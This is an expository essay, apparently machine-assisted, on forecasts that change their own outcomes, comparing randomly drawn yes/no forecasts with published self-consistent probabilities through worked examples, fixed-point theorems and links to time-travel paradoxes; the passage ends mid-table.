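# Drawing a forecast at random versus publishing a probability, when forecasts change outcomes

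## When a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts

A forecast of what people will do can change the outcome, because people hear it and may change their plans, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. A forecast of a bank failure can cause the failure, and a forecast of a crowded beach can keep the crowd away. Since the 1920s, economists, sociologists and philosophers have asked whether and how a public forecast of such events can be right. In some cases, announcing either a yes or a no would make the forecast false. One remedy is to draw a forecast at random and announce the result. Another is to announce a probability instead of a yes or no. Both remedies involve chance, but they work differently and make the forecaster right in different senses.

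Suppose a town has a single bridge into its center. At seven every morning, the radio station announces either that the bridge will jam at eight or that it will stay clear. Everyone listens and believes the forecast. If the station forecasts a jam, drivers take the train or put off the trip, and the bridge stays clear. If it forecasts a clear bridge, they all drive, and the bridge jams. Whichever forecast the station announces, the drivers' response makes it false.

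Better data would not help, because the announcer may know exactly how every driver will respond and still have no true forecast to read out. She can be right in private, by reading "jam" on air and writing "clear" in her notebook. The drivers just want to get across the bridge and have nothing against the station.

### Terms

A *forecast* is whatever the forecaster announces beforehand about the event. A *definite forecast* names one outcome or value without attaching a probability, such as "the bridge will jam" or "wheat will sell at 200 dollars a tonne". A *published probability* is a number p, such as 0.62, that the forecaster announces as the chance of the event.

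The *reaction function* g gives the chance of the event after people have reacted to a given forecast. For the town's definite forecasts, g("jam") = 0 and g("clear") = 1. If the station switches to percentages, g needs a value for every p from 0 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that g(p) = 1 − p². Announcing 0 percent then makes a jam certain, as "clear" did, and announcing 100 percent prevents one, as "jam" did. Announcing 50 percent leads to a jam with chance 0.75.

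A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. For a published probability this means g(p) = p, so p must be a *fixed point* of g, a value that the function returns unchanged. In the town, a forecast of 50 percent is not self-consistent, since g(0.5) = 0.75. A forecast of 62 percent is self-consistent to the nearest percentage point, since g(0.62) is about 0.62. The exact fixed point is 0.618..., the positive solution of 1 − p² = p.

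The town's reaction is *contrarian*, meaning that the more firmly the station forecasts a jam, the less likely the jam becomes. Raising the announced chance from 50 to 80 percent cuts the actual chance from 75 to 36 percent. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models drivers who choose between two routes, and calls them "hermits" because each wants to do the opposite of what the others do. It also describes "trackers", who want to do the same as everyone else, such as bank depositors who withdraw their money if they expect others to. If depositors believe whatever a forecaster tells them, a forecast of a bank run causes one and a forecast of calm prevents one. Both definite forecasts are then self-consistent, whereas neither is for the radio station.

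A *jump* is a point where a tiny change in the forecast changes the reaction by a fixed amount. Suppose a different town runs free buses whenever the announced chance of a jam is 50 percent or more, and the buses lower the actual chance from 0.8 to 0.3. Then g(0.499) = 0.8 and g(0.5) = 0.3. No forecast is self-consistent, because the actual chance is 80 percent after any announcement below 50 percent and 30 percent after any other. A jump does not always rule out a self-consistent forecast. If the buses lowered the chance from 0.4 to 0.3, an announcement of 40 percent would still be correct. Jumps are common wherever officials act on cut-offs. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that school counselors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold.

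A forecaster is *calibrated* if the event happens on a fraction p of the occasions when she announces a probability of p. If she announces a 62 percent chance of a traffic jam on 100 mornings, there should be a jam on about 62 of them. Calibration is a standard for a record of published probabilities, so a single morning can't show whether she meets it.

### Where the question comes from

In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), a book on economic forecasting, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that the economy was regular enough for the forecasting methods of the time. He also argued that, however good the methods became, people's reactions to a widely accepted forecast would upset it. If the forecaster issues a corrected forecast that allows for the reaction, people react to that one too, and so on without end.

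Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who is on the train to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes should get off early if Moriarty expects him at Dover. But Moriarty can work that out, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and Moriarty can work that out too. Unlike the drivers, Holmes wants Moriarty's prediction to fail. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, calls reactions "vicious" if they aim to falsify the prediction and "weak" if they are predictable and have no such aim. The drivers' reaction is weak but still defeats both definite forecasts, so the difficulty does not depend on hostility.

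Two replies appeared in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which can move voters in either direction. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe a bandwagon effect, in which voters shift toward the leading party, and an underdog effect, in which they shift toward the trailing one. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, treated the problem more generally, using a commodity market as their model. Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, describes their question as whether a forecaster can make a public prediction that comes true even though the people whose decisions shape the economy believe it.

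Both papers concluded that such a prediction exists under certain assumptions. The forecast must be a number, and the quantity it predicts must have finite lower and upper bounds. The reaction must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Harel explains that Grunberg and Modigliani also assumed the forecaster can already predict correctly in private. That requires knowing how people form expectations and act on them, so they held that the reaction to a public forecast must be knowable too. Given a bounded quantity and a continuous reaction, a fixed-point theorem from topology guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast.

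The philosopher Roger Buck discussed such a case in 1963. An agricultural economist foresees a glut of wheat and announces a low price. Growers believe him and plant other crops, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. To use invented numbers, suppose the final price is 300 dollars a tonne minus half the announced price. If he announces 100 dollars, growers cut back and wheat sells at 250. If he announces 200, it sells at 200. His first forecast defeated itself, but he could have made a correct one by announcing a single price, without using probabilities.

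A forecaster may not find the self-consistent number by trial and error. In the town with the bridge, suppose the announcer starts at 50 percent, learns that this leads to a 75 percent chance of a jam, and announces 75 the next day. The actual chance falls to 44 percent. She announces 44 and it rises to 81. Further corrections take her to 35 and then 88, and the swings keep widening. This is a numerical example of Morgenstern's regress, and it occurs even though 62 percent would have been self-consistent. Buck thought that correct public prediction was possible when the chain of corrections converges. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied that he had misunderstood their theorem, which establishes that a correct forecast exists whether or not repeated corrections would lead to it.

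Researchers still dispute how often the assumptions hold. Grunberg and Modigliani thought they normally do, and Grunberg argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. Harel collects objections from several critics. In a two-candidate election with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so the reaction cannot be continuous. Newspapers and readers round poll numbers. Retailers price goods at $39.99 because they expect demand to drop at $40, and if they are right, demand does not respond continuously to price. One critic, Richard Henshel, suggested that the theorem might not apply to anything.

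That last charge goes too far. Continuity guarantees a self-consistent forecast, but one can exist without it, as the 40 percent in the bus example did, and Harel himself concludes only that such cases need examining one at a time. The ten-voter objection is also much weaker once the forecaster publishes a candidate's chance of winning, because a chance can take any value between 0 and 1 however few people vote. In practice, the forecaster also has to know the reaction function. As Palacio-Vera points out, this includes knowing how far people will believe her, and a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster ever finds. Jordan found a further limit on the 1954 result. In his model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction is guaranteed only if it draws on a very narrow class of data.

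The 1954 argument doesn't apply to the radio station as long as it announces only "jam" or "clear", because the argument works only for forecasts that can take any value in a continuous range. Morgenstern's pessimism is therefore right about the station, even though Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani are right about the wheat.

### Two remedies for the radio station

The station could toss a coin every morning and announce "jam" on heads and "clear" on tails, without giving a probability. The coin's odds are the *lottery*, and the forecast that goes on air is the *draw*. Drivers react to the draw as they would to any other definite forecast. Over 100 mornings the station forecasts about 50 jams, and about 50 occur, all on mornings when it forecast "clear". Every announcement is false, but jams and clear mornings each occur with the probability the lottery gives them, which is a *match in distribution*.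 The match requires the right odds. A lottery that drew "jam" on 80 percent of mornings would produce jams on only 20 percent.

Alternatively, the station could publish a probability, announcing every morning that the chance of a jam is 62 percent. Some drivers stay home in response, and the bridge jams with a chance of about 62 percent. The station doesn't draw its forecast at random, so the only randomness left is in the traffic. The announcement is self-consistent each day, and over the months the station's record is calibrated.

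The same town therefore has jams on about 50 mornings in 100 under the lottery and about 62 under the published probability. The station also cannot use the number from one remedy in the other. If it published the lottery's 50 percent as the chance of a jam, drivers would react to that number, and the bridge would jam on 75 mornings in 100.

People may react to something other than what the forecaster announces, whether she announces a definite forecast drawn by lottery or a probability. A driver who knows that a coin flip chose the forecast might ignore it and plan for even odds. A driver who hears "62 percent" might take it to mean "there will be a jam" and stay home. Rounding has a similar but smaller effect, as when a poll puts a candidate at 42.8752 percent and voters read it as 43. In each case, the reaction function differs from the one the forecaster had in mind, so the odds or probability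 she chose may be wrong.

"Correct" can mean that the announcement comes true on the day, which never happens under the coin toss. It can also mean a match in distribution, or calibration. A weaker standard, a *match on average*, requires only that the mean of the announced numbers equal the frequency of the event. Suppose the station keeps its coin but says "100 percent" for heads and "0 percent" for tails. Its announcements average 50 percent and jams occur on half of all mornings, so they match on average. Their calibration could hardly be worse, because jams occur on exactly the mornings when the station announces 0 percent. Perdomo reads the 1954 papers as requiring only a match on average, and has shown that a forecaster who randomizes over probabilities can meet much stricter standards however people react.

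## Drawing a definite forecast at random

The radio station's fair coin works because the drivers all react to the forecast in the same way. Few audiences are so uniform, since some drivers miss the broadcast and others have to cross whatever they hear. The station needs only two numbers to find odds that still give a match in distribution.

### The matching odds

Let a be the chance of the event after the forecaster announces "yes", and b the chance after she announces "no". For the station, a = g("jam") and b = g("clear"). If she draws "yes" with probability q, the event has probability

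qa + (1 − q)b.

For a match in distribution, the event must happen as often as she announces it, so this expression must equal q. Collecting the terms in q gives q(1 − a + b) = b, and therefore

q = b / (1 − a + b).

The denominator adds 1 − a, the chance that "yes" turns out false, to b, the chance that "no" turns out false. Neither can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 1 whenever the sum is above zero. The sum is zero only if a = 1 and b = 0, when both definite forecasts come true. Then the event has probability q for every q, so every lottery matches. A matching lottery therefore exists however the audience reacts to "yes" or "no". If exactly one of the two forecasts is certain to come true, the matching lottery draws that forecast with probability 1.

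The calculation assumes that people react to the announcement they hear, not to the lottery behind it. Farina and Perdomo (2026) make the same assumption in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. When a school department picks a predictive model at random, they assume that students respond to the chosen model's prediction about them, not to the mixture of models.

### What the match leaves out

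In the original town a = 0 and b = 1, so q = 1/2 and every announcement is false. Now suppose the drivers are less obedient. After "jam" the bridge still jams 20 percent of the time, and after "clear" it jams 90 percent of the time. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the formula gives q = 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53. Over 1,700 mornings the station can expect these counts:

| | Bridge jams | Bridge stays clear | Total |
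|---|---|---|---|
| Station announces "jam" | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Station announces "clear" | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | 900 | 800 | 1,700 |

The station announces a jam on 900 mornings and a jam occurs on 900 mornings, but only 180 mornings have both. It also correctly forecasts a clear bridge on 80 mornings, so 260 of its 1,700 forecasts are correct, or about 15 percent.

The totals agree because the errors cancel. On 720 mornings the station forecasts a jam that doesn't come, and on another 720 it misses one that does. The formula for q always balances the two kinds of error, since it is equivalent to q(1 − a) = (1 − q)b, but it doesn't keep the number of errors small. The lottery makes the forecasts match the outcomes in distribution, but individual forecasts can still be wrong.

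A station that cared only about how often its announcements were true wouldn't draw them at random. The share of true announcements is qa + (1 − q)(1 − b), a weighted average of a and 1 − b, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. In this town, announcing "jam" every morning would be right 20 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the lottery.

Matching can also be a bad goal. Suppose bank depositors do what they expect others to do, so that a forecast of a run leads to one 99 percent of the time, while a forecast of calm leads to a run 2 percent of the time. Then q = 0.02/0.03, or 2/3. To match in distribution, the forecaster would have to predict a run on two days out of three, and she would cause nearly all the runs she predicted. Her forecasts would be true almost 99 percent of the time. If she always forecast calm, they would be true 98 percent of the time, and runs would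 occur on only 2 days in 100. Here too, q is sensitive to small changes in the two chances. If they are 98 and 1 percent instead of 99 and 2, q falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Farina and Perdomo judge lotteries by another standard, performative stability. A lottery is stable if no single fixed forecast would have had a lower average loss on the outcomes that the lottery brought about. In one of their examples, the forecaster announces a number from 0 to 1. The outcome is 0 if the number is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. A forecaster who always switches to the number that would have been right last time alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Choosing between 0 and 1 with a fair coin gives a match in distribution, but it isn't stable, because its squared error is always 1, while a constant 1/2 would have scored 1/4 against the same outcomes. The stable lottery they describe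 draws almost entirely from numbers at or just below 1/2.

### Longer lists of forecasts

Suppose the town has a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry, and the station forecasts which will be busiest. How people react to each forecast determines the chance that each crossing will be busiest. These chances define a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Here the forecast is the present state and the outcome is the next one.

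If pᵢⱼ is the chance of outcome j after forecast i, the station needs probabilities qⱼ that satisfy

qⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢ pᵢⱼ for every j.

A Markov chain's *stationary distribution* is the set of probabilities that it leaves unchanged in this way. For two outcomes, the equation reduces to the formula for q. For three, suppose that a forecast of "bridge" makes the tunnel and the ferry equally likely to be busiest, while either of the other forecasts makes the bridge busiest. The matching lottery then draws "bridge" half the time and "tunnel" and "ferry" a quarter of the time each. Every forecast is false, but the bridge is still busiest on half of all mornings, because it is busiest whenever the forecast is "tunnel" or "ferry".

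For any finite list of possible forecasts, there is a lottery over them whose probabilities match those of the outcomes it causes. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) gives a short proof for the case when each forecast leads to one definite outcome. The proof starts with any forecast, takes the outcome it causes as the next forecast, and repeats. Because the list is finite, the sequence eventually enters a cycle, and drawing each forecast on the cycle with equal probability gives a match. If "ferry" leads to the bridge, "bridge" to the tunnel and "tunnel" to the bridge, the station announces "bridge" or "tunnel" with equal probability and never "ferry". If the cycle has only one member, that forecast is self-consistent.

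When the reaction involves chance, averaging replaces the cycle. Any lottery leads to each outcome with some frequency, and those frequencies form the next lottery. The sequence may never settle. For example, if the radio station starts with a lottery that always draws "jam", it gets "clear", "jam", "clear" and so on. But the reaction turns the average of the first N lotteries into the average of lotteries 2 to N + 1. This drops the first lottery and adds one at the end, so no probability changes by more than 1/N. On a finite list of outcomes, the averages converge to a lottery that the reaction leaves exactly unchanged.

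Finding that lottery isn't hard for a station with three crossings, but it can be very hard when the list is long. Suppose the list contains every six-digit number, and exactly one of them opens a certain padlock. If the forecaster announces that number, it comes true. If she announces any other, the next number up comes true, with 999999 leading back to 000000. The only matching lottery always announces the number that opens the padlock, so anyone who can find the lottery can open it. Aaronson and Watrous use a reaction of this kind to prove a stronger result. When the length of the list grows exponentially, drawing from the matching lottery can be as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

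### When the list is infinite

The guarantee fails for some infinite lists. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) gives the example of a rule that turns every whole number n into n + 1. A charity would follow this rule if it announced how many people will donate and one more person than announced always did. Any lottery over whole numbers has a smallest number that it can draw, and that number never occurs as an outcome because the outcome is always higher than the forecast.

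An upper limit on the numbers doesn't guarantee that a matching lottery exists. Kryzhevich (2020), in *Invariant Measures for Interval Translations and Some Other Piecewise Continuous Maps*, gives a reaction on the range from 0 to 1 that has none. It sends x to x/2 if x is above 0, and sends 0 to 1. Suppose x is the share of the bridge's capacity that the station expects drivers to use. If the station forecasts any traffic, half that much turns up, but if it forecasts an empty bridge, the bridge is full.

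No single value is self-consistent, and no lottery matches in distribution either. The outcome is never 0, so a matching lottery would never draw 0. Every forecast it drew would be positive and every outcome would be half the forecast, so the average outcome would be half the average forecast. But a match requires the two averages to be equal, which is impossible because the average forecast would be positive.

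A random forecast can easily match the outcome on average. If the station announces 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, the mean announcement is 2/3. The outcome is 1 a third of the time and 1/2 otherwise, so its mean is also 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Little else matches. The station forecasts an empty bridge on a third of mornings, though the bridge is never empty, and it never forecasts a half-full bridge, which occurs on two thirds of mornings.

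The jump at 0 causes the failure. A theorem by Krylov and Bogolyubov guarantees a matching lottery for every continuous reaction on a compact space, such as a bounded interval that includes its endpoints. The theorem adds little for a single quantity on such an interval, because the 1954 argument already supplies a value that comes true without a lottery. It helps more when the possible values form a circle. Suppose the station forecasts the busiest moment of the day on a 24-hour clock, and traffic always peaks one hour after the announced time. The reaction is continuous and no forecast comes true, but drawing the time at random, with every moment equally likely, gives a match.

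A matching lottery can exist even when the reaction has jumps. Kryzhevich proved that one exists whenever the reaction divides the range into finitely many pieces and shifts each piece by a fixed amount. Suppose a beach ends up 40 percentage points fuller than forecast when the forecast is below 50 percent, and 50 points emptier when the forecast is 50 percent or more. If the first forecast is 0 and each outcome becomes the next forecast, the outcomes are 40, 80, 30, 70, 20, 60, 10, 50 and then 0 again. A lottery that draws each of these nine values with equal probability produces outcomes with the same distribution as its forecasts, although each forecast misses by 40 or 50 points.

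Even the halving reaction allows a close match, because the averaging argument doesn't depend on the length of the list until its last step. If the station draws from the hundred values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, each with probability 1 percent, the outcomes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, also with probability 1 percent each. The two lists differ only in that the station sometimes announces 1, which never happens, and never announces the smallest outcome. With a thousand values, the mismatch shrinks to a tenth of a percent. An exact match is impossible, but a forecaster who rounds would hardly notice the difference.

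*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a similar result for the hindsight standard. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, some lottery comes arbitrarily close to stability, however people react. No lottery reaches exact stability in an example with a jump at zero. Without convexity, even getting close can be impossible. In an example where the loss falls as the forecast moves away from the outcome, every lottery misses stability by at least 1/4.

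### The grandfather paradox

The same construction appears in physics. General relativity has solutions that contain *closed timelike curves*, which are paths through spacetime that loop back to their own past. Someone who followed one could kill her grandfather before he had children. She would then never be born, so nobody would kill him, and she would be born after all.

In *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines*, Deutsch (1991) reduced time-travel paradoxes to bits that travel around a loop in time. In one version, the bit flips on every trip but has to return in the state it left in. Neither 0 nor 1 meets that condition, but an even mixture of the two does, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves it unchanged. In Aaronson and Watrous's retelling, the time traveler is born with probability 1/2, and if she is born she goes back and kills her grandfather, so she is born with probability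 1/2.

This is the matching lottery with a = 0 and b = 1. "Born" corresponds to the forecast "yes" and makes the outcome "not born" certain. Deutsch used quantum mechanics and proved, by averaging repeated trips around the loop, that a finite system always has a consistent mixture. Aaronson and Watrous point out that ordinary probability is enough, because every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution.

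Deutsch also discusses a counterpart to the false announcements. Suppose the mixture describes a large collection of separate histories, half with a traveler who arrives from the future and half without. In a history where nobody arrives, the younger traveler sets off and must then arrive in that same history. Each history contradicts itself even though the mixture is unchanged. Deutsch avoids this by adopting the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics. In half the universes, an older traveler appears and turns the younger one back. In the other half, nobody appears, and the younger traveler leaves for a universe of the first kind. *The Metaphysics of D-CTCs* (2015) likewise applies the consistency condition to the whole ensemble of universes. *Time-Travel Paradox in a Bohmian Extension of Deutsch's Approach* (2026) argues that if each particle has one definite path instead, what counts as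 a consistent history is again an open question.

A forecaster doesn't need other universes, because a forecast of a jam on a clear morning is merely false, not a contradiction like a traveler who is both born and not born. In the station's records, mornings play the part that universes play for Deutsch. If the station wrongly announces "jam" on Monday, the jam that balances the error may occur on Tuesday, after an announcement of "clear".

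Deutsch also needed a rule for loops with many consistent mixtures, which correspond to a = 1 and b = 0. He proposed that the mixture that occurs is the one with the most entropy, or the most evenly spread. *Quantum fields on closed time-like curves* (2011) reaches the same choice by treating the loop as a long chain of repetitions and adding a little noise. The formula for q gives a simple version of this. If each of the two forecasts fails with the same small probability e, then a = 1 − e and b = e, so q = e/(2e) = 1/2 however small e is. Lopsided noise gives other odds, as in the example of the bank depositors. A forecaster has no reason to follow Deutsch's rule, since she can choose among the matching lotteries. If the depositors were perfectly obedient, she would do best to announce calm every time.

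### Does a random "A" or "B" promise too little?

In a forum thread, *The Value of Uncertainty Reduction*, someone asks how much to pay an oracle to learn their chance of losing their job within five years. The questioner then notices that a high number would lead them to work overtime and look for another job, which would lower the chance. They want the "equilibrium", or self-consistent, probability.

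One reply warns that a probability that stays correct once published may not exist if the listener is determined to prove the oracle wrong. Another suggests that the fixed points of Aaronson and Watrous would supply one. The objection is that their construction gives a weaker guarantee, because the predictor says either "A" or "B" at random instead of stating that A has a 25 percent chance and B a 75 percent chance.

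The objection is right that someone who hears "A" once can't work out the 25 and the 75 from it. With a contrarian audience, "A" is also probably false. Observers could estimate the odds from a long record of draws, but they could also estimate them from a record of the outcomes.

The best reply is that the weaker guarantee holds where the stronger one is unavailable. In the town with the free buses, no published probability is self-consistent, so a predictor who had to state a correct one could not give a forecast. If the station instead says only "jam" or "clear", and the town treats these as 100 and 0 percent, the buses run after "jam" and not after "clear". Then a = 0.3, b = 0.8 and q = 0.8/1.5. Over 1,500 mornings, the station announces about 800 jams, and about 800 occur.

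This answers the question of whether the oracle can match the world, but it is little help to a person worried about a job. Only about 25 percent of the forecasts drawn in the bus town come true, and a customer who pays for one answer about one job doesn't get enough forecasts for the errors to cancel. Another commenter in the thread says that an oracle whose words affect the outcome has to choose a forecast that is consistent with its results, and that sometimes there isn't one. This is true of published probabilities when the reaction jumps at the wrong point. It is true of definite forecasts drawn from a finite list only if each forecast has to come true on the day.

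## Publishing a probability that people react to

In the town with the free buses, no published probability is correct, because the reaction jumps. A short proof shows that whenever the reaction function g is continuous, at least one probability p satisfies g(p) = p and is therefore correct when published.

### The continuity theorem

Let h(p) = g(p) − p, the actual chance minus the announced one. Since g(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so h(0) is at least 0 and h(1) is at most 0. If g is continuous, h is too, and a continuous function can't change sign without equaling zero somewhere (the intermediate value theorem). So h(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and at that p the actual chance g(p) equals the announced probability p.

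*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, illustrates the argument with a square. The announced number runs along the bottom, the resulting outcome runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The reaction is a curve inside the square from the left edge to the right edge. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal.

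If the reaction is contrarian as well as continuous, there is exactly one correct number, because g falls while the diagonal rises. A crowd that follows the forecast can have several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers react so that

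g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the newspaper would be correct if it announced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance. The theorem doesn't determine which one to announce, though the choice would matter greatly to the bank.

A correct forecast may also be useless. Palacio-Vera describes a group whose members all want to do what the others do, but who only partly believe the forecaster. When she announces that 7/8 of them will cooperate, only 7/16 do. If cooperation is always half the announced figure, the theorem still gives a correct forecast of zero, because nobody cooperates when she announces that nobody will. That would be a counterexample to Palacio-Vera's conclusion that no correct public prediction is possible when people only partly believe the forecaster.

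The size of the reaction determines whether a forecaster can reach a correct number by repeated correction. In the town where g(p) = 1 − p², raising the announcement by one point near 62 percent lowers the actual chance by about 1.24 points. Each correction overshoots by more than the previous error, so the announcer's swings kept widening. If instead a change in the announcement always changes the actual chance by at most some fixed fraction of that change, such as half, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one correct number and that repeated corrections converge to it.

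The same condition appears in machine learning, where engineers often retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions have influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that gives conditions under which such retraining converges. For a model that publishes a single probability and minimizes squared error, each retraining replaces p with g(p), and the theorem's condition is that the reaction is damped.

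With more than two outcomes, the forecaster publishes a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The pencil argument no longer works, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does. Under this theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lists of three probabilities form a filled triangle, and longer lists form its higher-dimensional counterparts, all of which are closed, bounded and convex. So if small changes in the published list make only small changes in the actual chances, at least one list matches the chances that result from publishing it.

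Suppose the chances that the bridge, the tunnel and the ferry will be the busiest crossing are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.24, each minus a fifth of the chance the station publishes for that crossing. If the station publishes a third for each, the actual chances are about 53, 29 and 17 percent. The correct list is 50, 30 and 20 percent, which matches the actual chances once it is published. Each round of corrections cuts the remaining error to a fifth, because changing a published chance moves the actual chance by only a fifth as much.

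In the clock example, traffic always peaks an hour after the announced time. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to the announced times because they form a circle, which isn't convex. But the station could instead publish a probability for each of the 24 hours, and the possible lists of probabilities form a convex set. If traffic responds by moving every published probability one hour later, the correct list gives each hour a probability of 1/24.

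### Shares and prices are not probabilities

Simon applied the fixed-point argument to a candidate's share of the vote, and Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to a price. The mathematics is the same for a probability once these quantities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A forecast that a candidate will get 52 percent of the vote comes true if she gets 52 percent. But a forecast that she has a 52 percent chance of victory can be correct about the chance, yet no single result will equal 52 percent, because she either wins or loses.

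Some prediction market contracts pay a fixed sum if a candidate wins, so their price indicates a probability. Others pay in proportion to the candidate's share of the vote, so their price indicates an expected share. In the model of voting in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), the expected share changes continuously with the political climate, but the winner changes abruptly when the share passes one half.

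A continuous effect on the vote share can therefore become a jump in the chance of winning. Suppose that publishing a probability p of victory for candidate A makes some of her supporters stay home, so that her share is 0.55 − 0.1p. Her share falls steadily from 55 percent when the forecast is certain defeat to 45 percent when it is certain victory. But she wins only if her share is above one half, which happens exactly when p is below 1/2.

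### No correct number

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, use the same reaction to show that a forecaster can't guarantee calibration when someone who controls the event sees the forecast first. If the forecaster announces less than 50 percent, the event is certain, and the announcement is more than 50 points too low. If the forecaster announces 50 percent or more, the event is impossible, and the announcement is at least 50 points too high. So replacing "yes" and "no" with a probability doesn't solve the problem by itself, because every probability the forecaster could announce is wrong under this reaction.

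Other jumps cause smaller errors. Perdomo gives a reaction in which the actual chance is one percentage point above any announcement up to 50 percent and one point below any higher one, so every announcement is wrong by just one point. In general, if the actual chance is above the announcement just before a jump and below it just after, the two errors add up to the height of the jump, so the smaller error is at most half that height. The buses lower the chance of a jam from 80 to 30 percent, and an announcement of 50 percent is 20 points off. When no number is correct, a forecaster can still achieve a weaker kind of correctness by randomizing between numbers on either side of the jump.

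It is harder to establish how often real audiences react against a published probability. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a high market price for the front-runner can make supporters complacent while mobilizing the other side. It cites the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election as suggestive cases, but concedes that they prove little. If a market puts A at 85 percent and B wins, the forecast may have caused the upset, it may have been wrong, or it may have been correct, since an event with a true 85 percent chance fails to happen 15 times in 100. Nobody can observe the same election without the forecast to check whether it caused the upset.

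### A crowd with different thresholds

Foster and Hart's agent is a single decision-maker with one cut-off, but a crowd usually has many cut-offs. In Palacio-Vera's traffic model, each driver switches from one route to the other when the share of other drivers on the first reaches her own critical value, which depends on how much she likes each route. The drivers in the radio station's town could differ similarly, each staying home once the published chance of a jam reaches her own cut-off.

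If every driver's threshold is 50 percent, everyone drives when the station announces 49 percent and nobody drives when it announces 50. If the thresholds are instead spread evenly between 40 and 60 percent, a quarter of the drivers stay home when the station announces 45 percent, half when it announces 50, and three quarters when it announces 55. The share who drive then falls gradually as the announced probability rises, even though each driver still switches abruptly.

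That gives the number of cars, but the station needs the chance of a jam. Palacio-Vera's simplest assumption is that the chance of an event is proportional to the share of people who act in the relevant way. If the chance of a jam equals the share of drivers who set out, a forecast of 50 percent is correct, because half the drivers then set out and the bridge jams half the time.

The station has almost no room for error if the drivers' thresholds are too close together. If they all lie between 49 and 51 percent, the reaction is still continuous and announcing 50 is correct, but announcing 51 empties the bridge and announcing 49 fills it. If many drivers share a round-number threshold, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose a tenth of the drivers have a threshold of exactly 50 percent and the rest are spread evenly from 40 to 60. The actual chance is then 55 percent just below an announcement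 of 50 and 45 percent at 50 itself, so it jumps again and no number is correct. Announcing 50 would be only 5 points off, though.

A real crowd is also finite, so its reaction always has small jumps. With 10,000 drivers and 10,000 different thresholds, each driver who stays home lowers the chance by a hundredth of a percentage point. The station can publish a probability within half a jump of the resulting chance, which here is a two-hundredth of a point. The continuity theorem doesn't apply to such a crowd, but the error is far too small to detect.

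Differences in drivers' thresholds don't smooth out a cut-off in the event itself. Suppose the bridge jams if and only if more than 70 percent of drivers set out. If thresholds are spread evenly from 40 to 60 percent, more than 70 percent drive exactly when the announced chance of a jam is below 46 percent. A jam is then certain below 46 percent and impossible at 46 percent or above, so no published chance of a jam is correct. The station could still correctly forecast the share of drivers, provided that their reaction to that forecast is continuous.

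Elections have such a cut-off, and the unpredictability of individual voters does little to smooth it. If a million voters each decide partly at random and independently of one another, this randomness typically shifts the overall share by about 0.05 percentage points. Suppose candidate A's expected share is 0.55 − 0.1p, where p is the published probability that she wins. Publishing 50 percent would then be correct, but publishing 49 percent would give her about a 98 percent chance of winning, and publishing 51 percent would give her about a 2 percent chance.

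Uncertainty that affects all voters together helps much more. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* models it as an electoral state that shifts many votes at once. If late news typically moves A's share by two points in either direction, her chance of winning is about 69 percent after an announcement of 40 percent, 50 after 50, and 31 after 60. Her chance changes gradually enough that a forecaster who rounds to the nearest percentage point can still publish a nearly accurate probability.

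### The averaging error

Both remedies use a number between 0 and 1, and it's easy to assume that the numbers agree. Take the less obedient drivers for whom the bridge jams with a chance of 0.9 after "clear" and 0.2 after "jam". The matching lottery draws "jam" with probability 0.53. Suppose that drivers treat a published 0 percent like "clear" and a published 100 percent like "jam", so that g(0) = 0.9 and g(1) = 0.2. If their reaction to p were the average of these two reactions, weighted by p, then

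g(p) = 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.9 − 0.7p.

The fixed point would be 0.9/1.7, which is again 0.53. A forecaster could work out the lottery, publish its odds and be right.

But the two end values don't determine what happens between them. The following reactions all have g(0) = 0.9 and g(1) = 0.2, and all have the same matching lottery:

| Reaction to a published p | Correct published probability |
|---|---|
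| 0.9 − 0.7p | 0.53 |
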